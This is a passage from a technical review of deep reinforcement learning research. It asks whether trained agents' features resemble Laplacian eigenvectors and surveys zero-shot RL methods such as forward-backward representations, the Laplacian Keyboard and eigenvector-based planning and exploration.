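The theory in the last few sections predicts what features value learning and self-prediction should produce, but ordinary agents only partly meet its assumptions. To test the predictions, researchers have to train an agent on its normal task and then examine its last hidden layer. Smooth features there are weak evidence for the spectral theory, because value functions are usually smooth too. For example, if a network on the four-state chain learned a single feature equal to V^π, that feature, after subtracting its average, would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the second Laplacian eigenvector. Good evidence for the theory therefore has to include a property that a network specialised to its own value function would lack. Most studies of trained agents addressed other questions and provide only indirect evidence on this one.

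### States that share a symmetry or an action

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, asked which states a trained network represents alike. They considered two reasons for doing so. Two states may be equivalent under a symmetry of the task, which is a relabelling g of the states and h of the actions that changes no transition probability or reward:

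P(s′|s, a) = P(g(s′)|g(s), h(a)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a)).

In a 2 by 2 grid with the goal in one corner, for example, swapping the axes exchanges the two cells next to the goal and also exchanges "up" with "right". Those cells are equivalent, although their best actions differ. Grouping equivalent states gives a smaller MDP with the same solution, a reduction known as an MDP homomorphism. The other reason to group two states is that they have the same best action.

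Halvagal and colleagues trained two agents, DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), on overhead pictures of a labyrinth that neuroscientists had used to study navigation in mice. The route to the goal had six two-way choices. PPO adjusts the policy directly and learns a value function only to reduce noise in the policy updates. The two networks were identical up to their output layers. After training, the researchers recorded each layer's activity in every state, subtracted the mean, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of states.

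The DQN and PPO agents both solved the maze but had different features. In DQN, symmetric states had similar features but states with the same best action did not, and the reverse was true of PPO. DQN's value estimates were also more accurate than those of PPO's critic.

The two groupings differ enough for this contrast to be meaningful. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, which accounts for some residual same-action similarity in DQN. Only 5% of the same-action pairs are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the pattern in PPO.

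DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN replays old experience, while PPO learns only from data its current policy collects. To separate this difference from the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns action values from its current policy's data. On a smaller labyrinth with four levels of junctions, where they also retrained DQN and PPO, Deep SARSA grouped symmetric states as DQN did. The objective therefore seems to matter more than the source of the data. This control used random starting positions and extra rewards for approaching the goal.

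The pattern was weaker outside the maze. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in the Atari game Pong, mirror images served as a stand-in for symmetric states. Both CartPole networks grouped states by action, but only DQN's features were more similar for mirror images than for random pairs. In Pong, DQN's features showed this effect only slightly, and PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers.

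These results fit a network specialised to its value function better than one that has learned Laplacian eigenvectors. If both ends of the chain gave a reward, states 1 and 4 would be equivalent and have the same value under the random walk. But the second eigenvector gives them opposite signs, so a network whose features were the two smoothest eigenvectors would give them a similarity of −1 after centring. The labyrinth does not cleanly separate the two accounts, because two dead ends off the same junction would have similar features under either. Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's grouping to the value function, which has the same symmetries as the maze. Comparing states that are equally far from the goal but not equivalent would show whether the network represents anything beyond value.

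### Transfer between Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues expected symmetric features to transfer better. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer and continued training on another game. The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| First game, then second game | DQN from scratch | DQN after first game | PPO from scratch | PPO after first game |
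|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN did better when it had first trained on another game in five of the six cases, and PPO did in one, but four of DQN's five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the runs from scratch. Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's one large loss, when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, to the change from a vertical to a horizontal symmetry. But Breakout has the same kind of symmetry as Space Invaders, and training on it first did not hurt DQN on Pong. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry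 and transfer as a correlation and say that more seeds would be preferable.

### Features that collapse onto actions

When a classifier trains long after it has fit its data, the last-layer features of all examples in a class tend towards a single vector, and the vectors for different classes spread out at equal angles. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for the same arrangement in policy networks, with actions in place of classes. This would be an extreme form of PPO's grouping by action. With four actions, the cosine between any two action vectors would be −1/3.

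They found it in a small grid world and in a version of a car-racing task with discrete actions, but not in Breakout or Pong. The grid world met three conditions:

- the agent explores every state;
- each action is the best one in the same number of states;
- the agent visits all states equally often.

Because real games rarely meet these conditions, Zhou and colleagues fixed the output layer to the equal-angle arrangement from the start. They report faster and more stable learning in more than ten environments. They also prove that, with this layer fixed, the features collapse at the optimum even when states are unbalanced, but the proof treats each state's features as free parameters.

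A fully collapsed layer would be almost useless for estimating values. On the chain, stepping right is best in all four states, so they would share one feature vector. A linear critic on that layer could output only a constant, and the best constant for V* = (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10) is 8.6. This is a reason to give the actor and critic separate networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that separate actors and critics extract different information in every on-policy algorithm and benchmark it covers. Actors did better with features common to all levels of a game than with features specific to one level. The spectral theory concerns value learning, so at most it describes the critic.

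### Six properties and transfer

The study closest to the Laplacian theory is *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022). They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a 15 by 15 grid maze, then froze the features and trained a new value network on them for each of 173 goal positions. They ran 30 kinds of agent five times each, varying the auxiliary task and the activation function and size of the feature layer. This gave 150 representations and 25,950 pairs of representation and goal.

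They measured six properties of each representation and compared these with the representation's average performance across the new goals. The table describes the representations that transferred best.

| Property | When it is high | Level in the best representations |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change little relative to the distance between feature vectors | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Successive states have closer features than random pairs do | Medium to high |
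| Diversity | States with similar values can still have different features | Medium to high |
| Orthogonality | The feature vectors of different states are nearly perpendicular | Medium |
| Sparsity | Most features are zero in any given state | Medium |

The sixth property, non-interference, measures how little an update in some states increases the errors in others. It is not among the characteristics listed for the best representations. The clearest pattern was in networks with rectified linear (ReLU) units, where performance dropped when complexity reduction or diversity was low. Representations with similar properties could still transfer very differently. The best representations were never at the extremes of these properties, so none is worth maximising for its own sake.

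Dynamics awareness is the property related to the Laplacian. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average feature distance between successive states to the average feature distance between random pairs of states. For the random walk on the chain, it is 0.41 if the only feature is the second eigenvector, −0.41 if it is the fourth, and 0.40 if it is V^π. A high score therefore can't show whether a network has learned smooth eigenvectors or only its value function.

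Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow on the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, then froze its features and used them to learn other modes of the same game. The features generally transferred, but their dynamics awareness ended at a medium-low level. In Space Invaders and Breakout, learning from the reward moved the features away from temporal smoothness and left their dynamics awareness well below that of the same network before training. The starting level was high because random networks already give successive frames similar features, so a low score after training is more informative than a high one. Wang and colleagues suggest that high dynamics awareness suits tasks such as reaching a goal and may be unnecessary in Atari.

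### Can a linear learner reuse the last layer?

In the maze, features transferred only when the new value function was a non-linear network. With a linear value function, no pre-trained representation beat learning from scratch, whatever auxiliary task it was trained with. This is evidence against the view that the last hidden layer is a general set of linear features. Wang and colleagues suspect that reusable features may form in earlier layers.

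Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025), in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, offer another explanation, which is that a trained DQN can give different states highly correlated feature vectors. In a 4 by 4 grid, linear Q-learning failed when the average correlation between states' feature vectors was 0.89, but learned quickly when it was −0.07. They added a penalty on this correlation to DQN's loss, froze the resulting features and trained linear Q-learning on them. The linear learner did well on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also adapted to slightly altered rewards, although this is a smaller change than moving the goal to the far side of a maze.

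Highly correlated features can still have a good span. Suppose the features on the chain are the constant 1 and a second eigenvector with a typical size of 0.1 instead of 1. All the states then have nearly identical feature vectors. The span is unchanged, but gradient descent on a least-squares fit learns the second weight 100 times more slowly than the first. Sathish and colleagues' result, like Ghosh and Bellemare's stability results, concerns how easily a learner can find the weights. It does not show which functions an ordinary DQN's features can express.

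### Loss of feature rank

More research has measured how many independent directions the features use. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) define the effective rank of the feature matrix as the number of its largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of them all. They trained DQN on fixed datasets of recorded Atari play (offline reinforcement learning). After an initial period, the effective rank fell to between 20 and 100 of a possible 512, and scores generally fell with it. Agents that kept collecting data showed the same effect when they made many gradient updates per step.

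Experiments on grid worlds and Atari narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the training | Did the rank still fall? |
|---|---|
| Four times as much data | Yes |
| A new network at each round of fitting | Yes |
| Evaluating a fixed policy instead of improving it | Yes |
| Fitting Monte Carlo returns instead of bootstrapped targets | No |
| Fitting the exact Q* directly | No |

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each round of fitting is incomplete. A pattern that is easy for the network to fit keeps almost all of its size, while a harder one shrinks more. With bootstrapping, the output becomes part of the next target, so the shrinkage compounds. If one pattern keeps 90% of its size per round and another keeps 50%, after ten rounds they have 35% and 0.1% left (ignoring transitions and discounting).

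Lyle and Rowland's TD flow has a similar effect, and the rank measure doesn't distinguish its ordering by smoothness from a real loss of information. In the reward-free example with two features on the chain, the effective rank would be 1 even though the span still contained the two smoothest eigenvectors. The Monte Carlo result doesn't single out the spectral explanation either, because in the same idealised model with a reward, Monte Carlo features also end up as multiples of V^π and so have rank 1. It would be a better test to identify the directions that survive than to count them.

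Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues questioned whether low rank causes poor performance in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022). Rank and score rose together in a narrow range of settings like those in the earlier work, but the relationship disappeared across a broad range, where some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best. In 256 configurations on two Atari games, rank and score were strongly correlated for networks with ReLU units but not for networks with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54, so rank largely reflected such training and design choices.

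They also found that rank typically goes through three phases in offline DQN with ReLU units. It drops within a few updates while the network learns simple behaviour, which does no harm. Then it rises as the agent learns to play well, and in some runs it finally collapses along with the score. They saw this collapse only in offline TD learning, where many units had stopped responding to any input. A low rank can therefore mean that training has barely begun or that it has gone on too long.

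Effective rank does not always collapse in agents that gather their own data. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the effective rank of an ordinary DQN on MinAtar's Breakout rose from about 107 to 119 out of a possible 128 during training.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied loss of rank separately from growth in the value estimates. They made 612 runs of two actor-critic algorithms on simulated robots, with critics 2,048 units wide and no normalisation, a deliberately fragile design. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant and its rank collapsed, but at 16 updates per step the agent kept improving and no run diverged. On the Walker2d and Ant robots, some runs diverged. The table shows how well three early measurements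 predicted which ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurement after 15,000 steps | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Fraction of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank was about as good a warning of divergence as the growth in values. The two began at about the same time, so the fall in rank may be another symptom. The rank lost at the very start of learning was harmless, since it also occurred on HalfCheetah.

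Whether two networks differ in rank can depend on which matrix is measured. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of PPO network to control walking robots, with comparable returns. The effective rank of the features differed by about 17 to 24 between the two kinds. They also measured how many independent directions the actions respond to when the observations change, and this rank was almost the same for both kinds over all states, at 9.77 and 9.85. But one kind's rank was higher by 1.36 when most feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while the other's differed by only 0.11.

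### Curved features in continuous control

Rank measures the dimension of the flat space that the features span, but the features can have fewer degrees of freedom than that. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of degrees of freedom in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*. Their estimator divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. For points spread evenly along a line, this ratio exceeds 2 half the time, and on a surface it exceeds 1.41 half the time.

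One study trained networks on recorded expert behaviour to output joint torques for five simulated bodies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove the last-layer features into a space with no more dimensions than there were torques. Within that space, the features often lay on a curved surface of even lower dimension. In one HalfCheetah network, the features had 3.6 degrees of freedom in a flat space of about five dimensions. Networks made larger errors on new data when their features had fewer degrees of freedom than the torques. Above that threshold, the best number depended on the amount of data and how noisy it was.

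These networks learned to imitate an expert, not to estimate values, so the result is not direct evidence about TD learning. But it does show that the number of degrees of freedom in a set of features can differ from the dimension of their span. For example, the features (x, x², x³) of a position x have one degree of freedom because they lie on a curve. On the four-state chain they still span three dimensions, and with a constant added they can represent every value function. So a low intrinsic dimension is not evidence against the linear theory.

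### Comparisons with the eigenvectors themselves

The most direct test would compare a trained agent's features with the Laplacian eigenvectors, or with the singular vectors of the resolvent. Researchers have mostly made this comparison on small problems, with networks trained to produce those vectors, as in Wu and colleagues' four-room grid. *A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces* (2022) uses Puddle World, a continuous navigation task, and needs a 10,000 by 10,000 successor matrix as the ground truth. These experiments test the training method rather than the features an agent learns from its reward.

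Machado and colleagues came closer to ordinary deep learning with a network that learned successor features from pixels. They ran a random policy, stacked the network's outputs into a matrix and took that matrix's eigenvectors. Because these eigenvectors came from the network itself, there was no independent standard to check them against. In the four-room comparison by Bellemare and colleagues, the networks learned value functions that the researchers had chosen, and the Atari test of random cumulants measured scores rather than features. No one seems to have directly compared learned features with an independent standard in an agent that learns only from the reward of a large environment.

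One obstacle is that the exact vectors require the transition probabilities between all states, which nobody can list for a video game. Another is that the agent's policy and data change throughout training, and the eigenvectors change with them, so the researcher has to choose which policy's eigenvectors to use. If the transitions are not symmetric, the right comparison also depends on whether the agent learns by TD or from Monte Carlo returns.

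The comparison with eigenvectors is also difficult when a large network is trained on a small problem. The widest feature layers in the maze experiments of Wang and colleagues had 640 units, while the agent could occupy only about 173 cells. That many features could span every function of the cells, including all the eigenvectors, without having any particular structure. A useful comparison would have to weight each feature direction by its singular value and include, as a baseline, the overlap that a network would show if it had learned only its own value function.

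These steps take little compute in a maze of that size. A standard solver finds all the eigenvectors of a 173 by 173 matrix in a fraction of a second. The 150 representations, which differ widely in how well they transfer, would make a good sample.

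## Do agents built on these features do better on new tasks?

Researchers can train a network to output Laplacian eigenvectors and test whether an agent built on them does well on new tasks. The usual test is zero-shot reinforcement learning, where the agent must produce a policy for a new reward function without further training. Universal successor features can do this, but researchers have to choose the base features first. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which learn the base features and the successor features together.

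### Forward-backward representations

The method trains two networks that each output d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) describes where the agent goes after taking action a in state s, and the backward network B(s′) describes s′ as a place to be reached. The vector z, also d numbers long, stands for a policy π_z, which always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. The networks should satisfy

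M^z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where M^z is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ under π_z, counted from the next state onwards, and ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the data. For a new reward r, the agent computes the task vector

z_r = average over states s in the data of r(s)B(s)

and follows the policy for z_r. If the factorisation is exact, this policy is optimal for any reward. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, sketch the proof:

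1. The action values of a policy are its successor measure times the reward. Substituting the factorisation gives F(s, a, z)·z_r as the action values of π_z, for every z.
2. Setting z = z_r gives F(s, a, z_r)·z_r as the action values of the chosen policy.
3. By definition, that policy takes the action that maximises this expression. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own action values, which makes it optimal.

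On the four-state chain, with all states equally common in the data, four features are enough. B(s′) can be a vector with a 4 in position s′ and zeros elsewhere, and F(s, a, z) can list the expected visits to each state. A reward of 1 in state 4 gives z_r = (0, 0, 0, 1), so F·z_r is the expected number of future visits to state 4, and the agent moves right.

The training loss is a TD loss for the successor measure, much like that of Blier and colleagues, plus a penalty that keeps the outputs of B close to orthonormal. F gives the successor features of B, up to a fixed matrix. Unlike with ordinary successor features, F = B = 0 does not minimise the loss, so the base features need no separate training criterion. With finitely many features in a continuous space, the factorisation can only be approximate, and the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B.

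### Which base features work best?

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features built on ten other kinds of base feature. They used 13 tasks in four simulated domains: reaching goals in a maze, and four movements each for a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The agents trained on three datasets recorded by different exploration methods, with ten random seeds each. They then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards or, in the maze, the goal itself. The table lists which features did well in the maze, walker and cheetah domains. Many methods did well on the quadruped, including random features.

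| Base features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank model of one-step transitions | Yes | No | No |
| Low-rank model of the data-gathering policy's successor measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained to predict the next state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained to predict the action between two states | No | Yes | Yes |
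| Five others, including autoencoders and contrastive learning | No | No | No |

To average over tasks, each score was divided by that of TD3 trained on the same data with the task's own rewards. Forward-backward representations reached 81%, and Laplacian eigenvectors came second with 74%. These are strong results for agents trained without rewards, although all the environments were deterministic and fairly small.

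Features can describe the state well but represent rewards poorly, as in the maze. The state there is just the agent's position, which an autoencoder reproduces easily. But a reward that is linear in position always increases towards one side, so it cannot be highest at a goal in the middle.

Agents using eigenvectors as features can do much better than the size of the features' span suggests. Touati and colleagues point out that on a ring of n states where the agent steps left or right, two features, a sine and a cosine, give optimal policies for reaching every state. With 100 states, these features capture only 2% of the squared norm of a single-goal reward, but the projected reward is a smooth hump centred on the goal, so the agent reaches the goal by climbing it. On the chain, the constant and the second eigenvector are not enough, because for a goal in state 2 the projected reward is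 highest in state 1. Adding the third eigenvector gives an optimal policy for each of the four goals.

They also explain why a low-rank model suits the successor measure better than the one-step transitions. A physical system changes little in a single step, so most smooth patterns have one-step eigenvalues close to 1 and are hard to tell apart. These differences grow over a long horizon. For example, the random walk on the 100-state ring has patterns with eigenvalues of 0.998 and 0.951, and their resolvent weights approach 507 and 20 as γ approaches 1.

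### Can one representation really serve every reward?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, examine when the exact factorisation exists. They let rewards depend on the action as well as the state and count the starting pair as a visit. In a finite problem, the successor measure is then a multiple of the resolvent, which is invertible, so its rank is the number of state-action pairs. A factorisation into d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, so an exact one needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. Under this definition, the chain would need eight features instead of four, and a continuous space would need infinitely many.

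They prove that with fewer features, the predicted optimal action values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. B compresses the reward into d numbers, so some non-zero reward has a task vector of zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero everywhere, however large the reward. For example, if B consists of the chain's two smoothest eigenvectors, the agent predicts zero for the reward (1, −1, −1, 1), although staying at either end is worth 10. This is a worst case. On the ring, policies for a useful family of rewards can be optimal with far fewer features than the theorem requires.

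Zheng and colleagues' other objection is that the usual convergence proof does not apply to the forward-backward method. That proof assumes a fixed policy, but in this method a change in F can also change π_z, and with it the target. They prove that an update then need not bring two estimates closer by a factor of γ, but this does not show that training fails.

The method was trained with exactly computed successor measures in an environment with three states and three actions. After 100,000 gradient steps, the error in the factorisation was still about 0.04. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, so F should not change either. The learned representation violated this property, and the predicted values did not transform as they should, but the violation was small, about 0.0001.

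Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, factorises only the successor measure of the policy that gathered the data, so F no longer depends on z and the target stays fixed. In the three-state problem, all errors fell below 10^-7 within 40,000 steps, though this target is easier to learn than the successor measures of a whole family of policies. Given a new reward, the agent chooses the action that maximises F(s, a)·z_r, which is one step of policy improvement. The agent of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues did the same in the grid with moving goals, and this method can fail in the same way when a task mixes positive and negative rewards.

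The table compares mean scores on the eight domains where the agent observes the state directly. The first four rows show returns and the others show success rates (%). The last column gives the best score among four other methods, including ICVF and HILP, which learn distances to goals.

| Domain | Laplacian | Forward-backward | One-step | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 400 | 379 | 619 |
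| Cheetah | 125 | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 462 | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 3 | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 9 | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 3 | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 6 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 4 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Across domains, including two with camera images, the one-step method scored on average 1.4 times as much as the original. About two thirds of that gain comes from the quadruped and the Jaco arm, and in five other domains the gain is within the spread across seeds. Still, giving up repeated policy improvement did notably little harm.

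Laplacian features do much worse here than in the earlier benchmark. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results, but the inconsistency persists. With 50 features, Chandrasekar and Machado found that Laplacian eigenvectors averaged 588 on the walker and forward-backward representations averaged 612 on the quadruped. Some of the difference may come from the data, but any single paper's ranking of these methods is weak evidence.

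### Why more features often don't help

In *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) raised the number of features from 25 to 400 in a continuous four-room maze. Performance did not improve and the Bellman error grew, which suggests that rank was not the main limitation there. They argue that training pushes a larger network to fit fine patterns in the successor measure, which are hard to predict, and that bootstrapping spreads the errors.

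Their remedy is to simplify the target by having the agent repeat each action k times. On the chain, this changes the random walk's eigenvalues from 1, 0.707, 0 and −0.707 to 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 when k = 2, and to 1, 0, 0 and 0 when k = 3. But repeating actions gives the agent less control. With k = 3, it always ends up in state 1 or state 4, so it can't stop at a goal in state 2.

Azad and colleagues bound the error in the optimal action values by a term for the value lost through repetition plus terms for the approximation. The part depending on the discarded eigenvalues shrinks as k grows, but it levels off at a constant even when those eigenvalues are zero, because repetition cannot remove the visit at time zero. The bound therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size.

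In their tests on three mazes and two manipulation tasks, moderate repetition, typically with k between 5 and 10, improved performance, but too much made it worse. Repetition also lengthens the horizon if the discount per decision stays the same. With a discount of 0.95, the horizon is 20 steps without repetition and about 195 with k = 10. But among settings with similar horizons, a lower discount with more repetition did better than a high discount alone.

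Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, blame the training tasks instead. Most methods train π_z on random d-dimensional unit vectors z. They prove that on these tasks the variance in return between policies is, on average, proportional to 1/d, so when d is large all policies have similar returns. Scaling down a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the small variance matters only if the noise in training doesn't shrink too.

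They instead drew tasks from the data. They summed the discounted features along pieces of recorded trajectories, scaled the sums to unit length and fitted a distribution to them. This improved scores by 20% on average. With random vectors, performance fell sharply beyond about 100 features and collapsed at 750 on the cheetah and walker, whereas with tasks from the data it stayed fairly stable up to 1,000. This is good evidence that policy training causes some of the trouble with large representations, although tasks drawn this way may neglect behaviour that is rare in the data.

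### The Laplacian Keyboard

Chandrasekar and Machado add a controller to handle rewards that a small basis cannot represent. Before any task arrives, their agent learns k Laplacian eigenvectors with ALLO and trains universal successor features on them, which gives a policy for every weight vector w. If the new reward lies in the span of the eigenvectors, one of these policies is optimal. Otherwise, the controller learns from the task's reward which w to use in each situation. It picks a w, the agent follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, and then the controller picks again. In their four-room example, the best policy for a five-eigenvector approximation of the reward never reached the goal, but following three policies for six steps each produced a near-optimal path.

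Switching between policies can greatly extend a small basis. On the chain, the second eigenvector alone gives two policies, always right and always left. A controller that can switch at every step can combine them into any policy that depends only on the state. But in this extreme case the controller has to learn the whole task itself, because choosing between the two policies at each step is the same as choosing between the two actions.

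The main test used the cheetah, quadruped and walker, with 30 runs per setting. For each task, the controller trained for 200,000 steps and chose a new w every five steps. The table shows results for one of the three datasets. Each gain is the agent's final return relative to that of the best single policy found by regressing the reward on the eigenvectors. Each ratio is the agent's total return during training divided by that of TD3, which started from scratch.

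| Domain | Gain, k = 5 | Gain, k = 10 | Gain, k = 50 | Ratio to TD3, k = 5 | Ratio to TD3, k = 10 | Ratio to TD3, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 98% | 15% | 0% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Quadruped | 4% | 3% | 26% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Walker | 444% | 447% | 72% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The largest percentages partly reflect how poor the single policies are with few eigenvectors. The comparison with TD3 measures how fast the agents learn the new task and doesn't count the recorded data that the Laplacian agent had already used. On some tasks the controller did worse than the single policy, for example by 20% when the cheetah walked backwards with k = 50, even though it could have chosen that policy every time. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute the shortfall to poor exploration. Starting the controller from the regression weights might fix this.

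Without the controller, using more than 20 to 50 eigenvectors helped little. The quadruped did best with only one, which tracked the height of its torso. The agent also nearly matched a method with hand-written reward features in a grid world where it had to collect items in a fixed order. In a related proposal, *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives both a policy for choosing subgoals and a policy for reaching them from one forward-backward representation.

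### Planning with eigenvectors

Eigenvectors also give a distance between states. If we divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, the squared distance between two states is proportional to their commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. On the chain, the commute time is 24 steps between states 1 and 4 and 8 steps between states 1 and 2. The second eigenvector alone gives estimates of 23.3 and 2, so a few smooth eigenvectors measure long distances well but are inaccurate for short ones.

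*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* builds an agent called ALPS on this distance. Its agent learns from recorded trajectories and plans in four steps:

1. It groups the recorded states into clusters by their scaled eigenvectors and connects clusters between which the data contain transitions.
2. Given a goal, it finds the shortest route through the clusters.
3. A policy that imitates the recorded behaviour proposes actions towards the next cluster on the route.
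4. The agent tries out variations of these actions in a learned model of the environment, executes the first action of the sequence that stays closest to the target, and plans again.

In three small mazes, a version of ALPS without the imitation policy reached the goal in 94% to 97% of attempts, while an otherwise similar planner with contrastive features did so in 57% to 62%. The larger test compared ALPS with six model-free methods on simulated robots.

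| Task | Best model-free method | ALPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, short training trajectories | 2% | 92% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short training trajectories | 3% | 62% |
| Humanoid, medium maze, short training trajectories | 88% | 68% |
| Ball, maze with teleporters, short training trajectories | 44% | 13% |
| Arm, moving two cubes | 40% | 2% |

The gains are largest where the agent has to join many short pieces of experience into a long route, and they come mostly from the clusters and the imitation policy. In the large ant maze with short training trajectories, the agent reached 95%, compared with 93% without the search in step 4 and 11% without the route through the clusters.

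The failures match known weaknesses of the Laplacian. A teleporter can drop the agent in a region it cannot leave, but the symmetrised Laplacian ignores direction and places entrances and exits close together, so the planner steers the agent toward teleporters. The early study with one-way doors suggested that directed features can help here. With two cubes, the eigenvectors describe the joint position of everything in the scene, so the same movement of one cube is represented differently when the other cube is in a different place.

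### Exploring with eigenvectors

An agent can also use eigenvectors to explore. An option is a policy with rules for when to start and stop. An eigenoption is an option whose reward is the change in one eigenvector's value from one state to the next. On the chain, the second eigenvector gives an option that moves right until state 4. It reaches state 4 from state 1 in three steps, while the random walk takes 12 on average.

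*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) tested whether these options also help an agent learn values. In grids of four and nine rooms, agents that learned a value for each precomputed eigenoption reached the goal sooner in nearly all layouts than agents that used the same options only to explore. The benefit was less reliable when the agent discovered its options while learning. In a few runs, it kept switching between options near the goal without reaching it. With images as input and a neural network for the values, the gain was small in nine rooms and absent in four.

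Exploration also matters when the agent has no labelled states from which to compute its task vector. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) have the agent estimate the vector from the rewards it receives. At each step it chooses the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for visiting features it is uncertain about. As a proof of concept, they tested this on a 9 by 9 grid with Laplacian and other features.

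### Useful features and learned features

All of these agents learned their features from a loss designed to produce them, usually before they saw any reward. Their successes are evidence that eigenvectors and successor measures help an agent that has to handle many tasks. An agent that learns a single game needs them much less, so it may not learn the same features.
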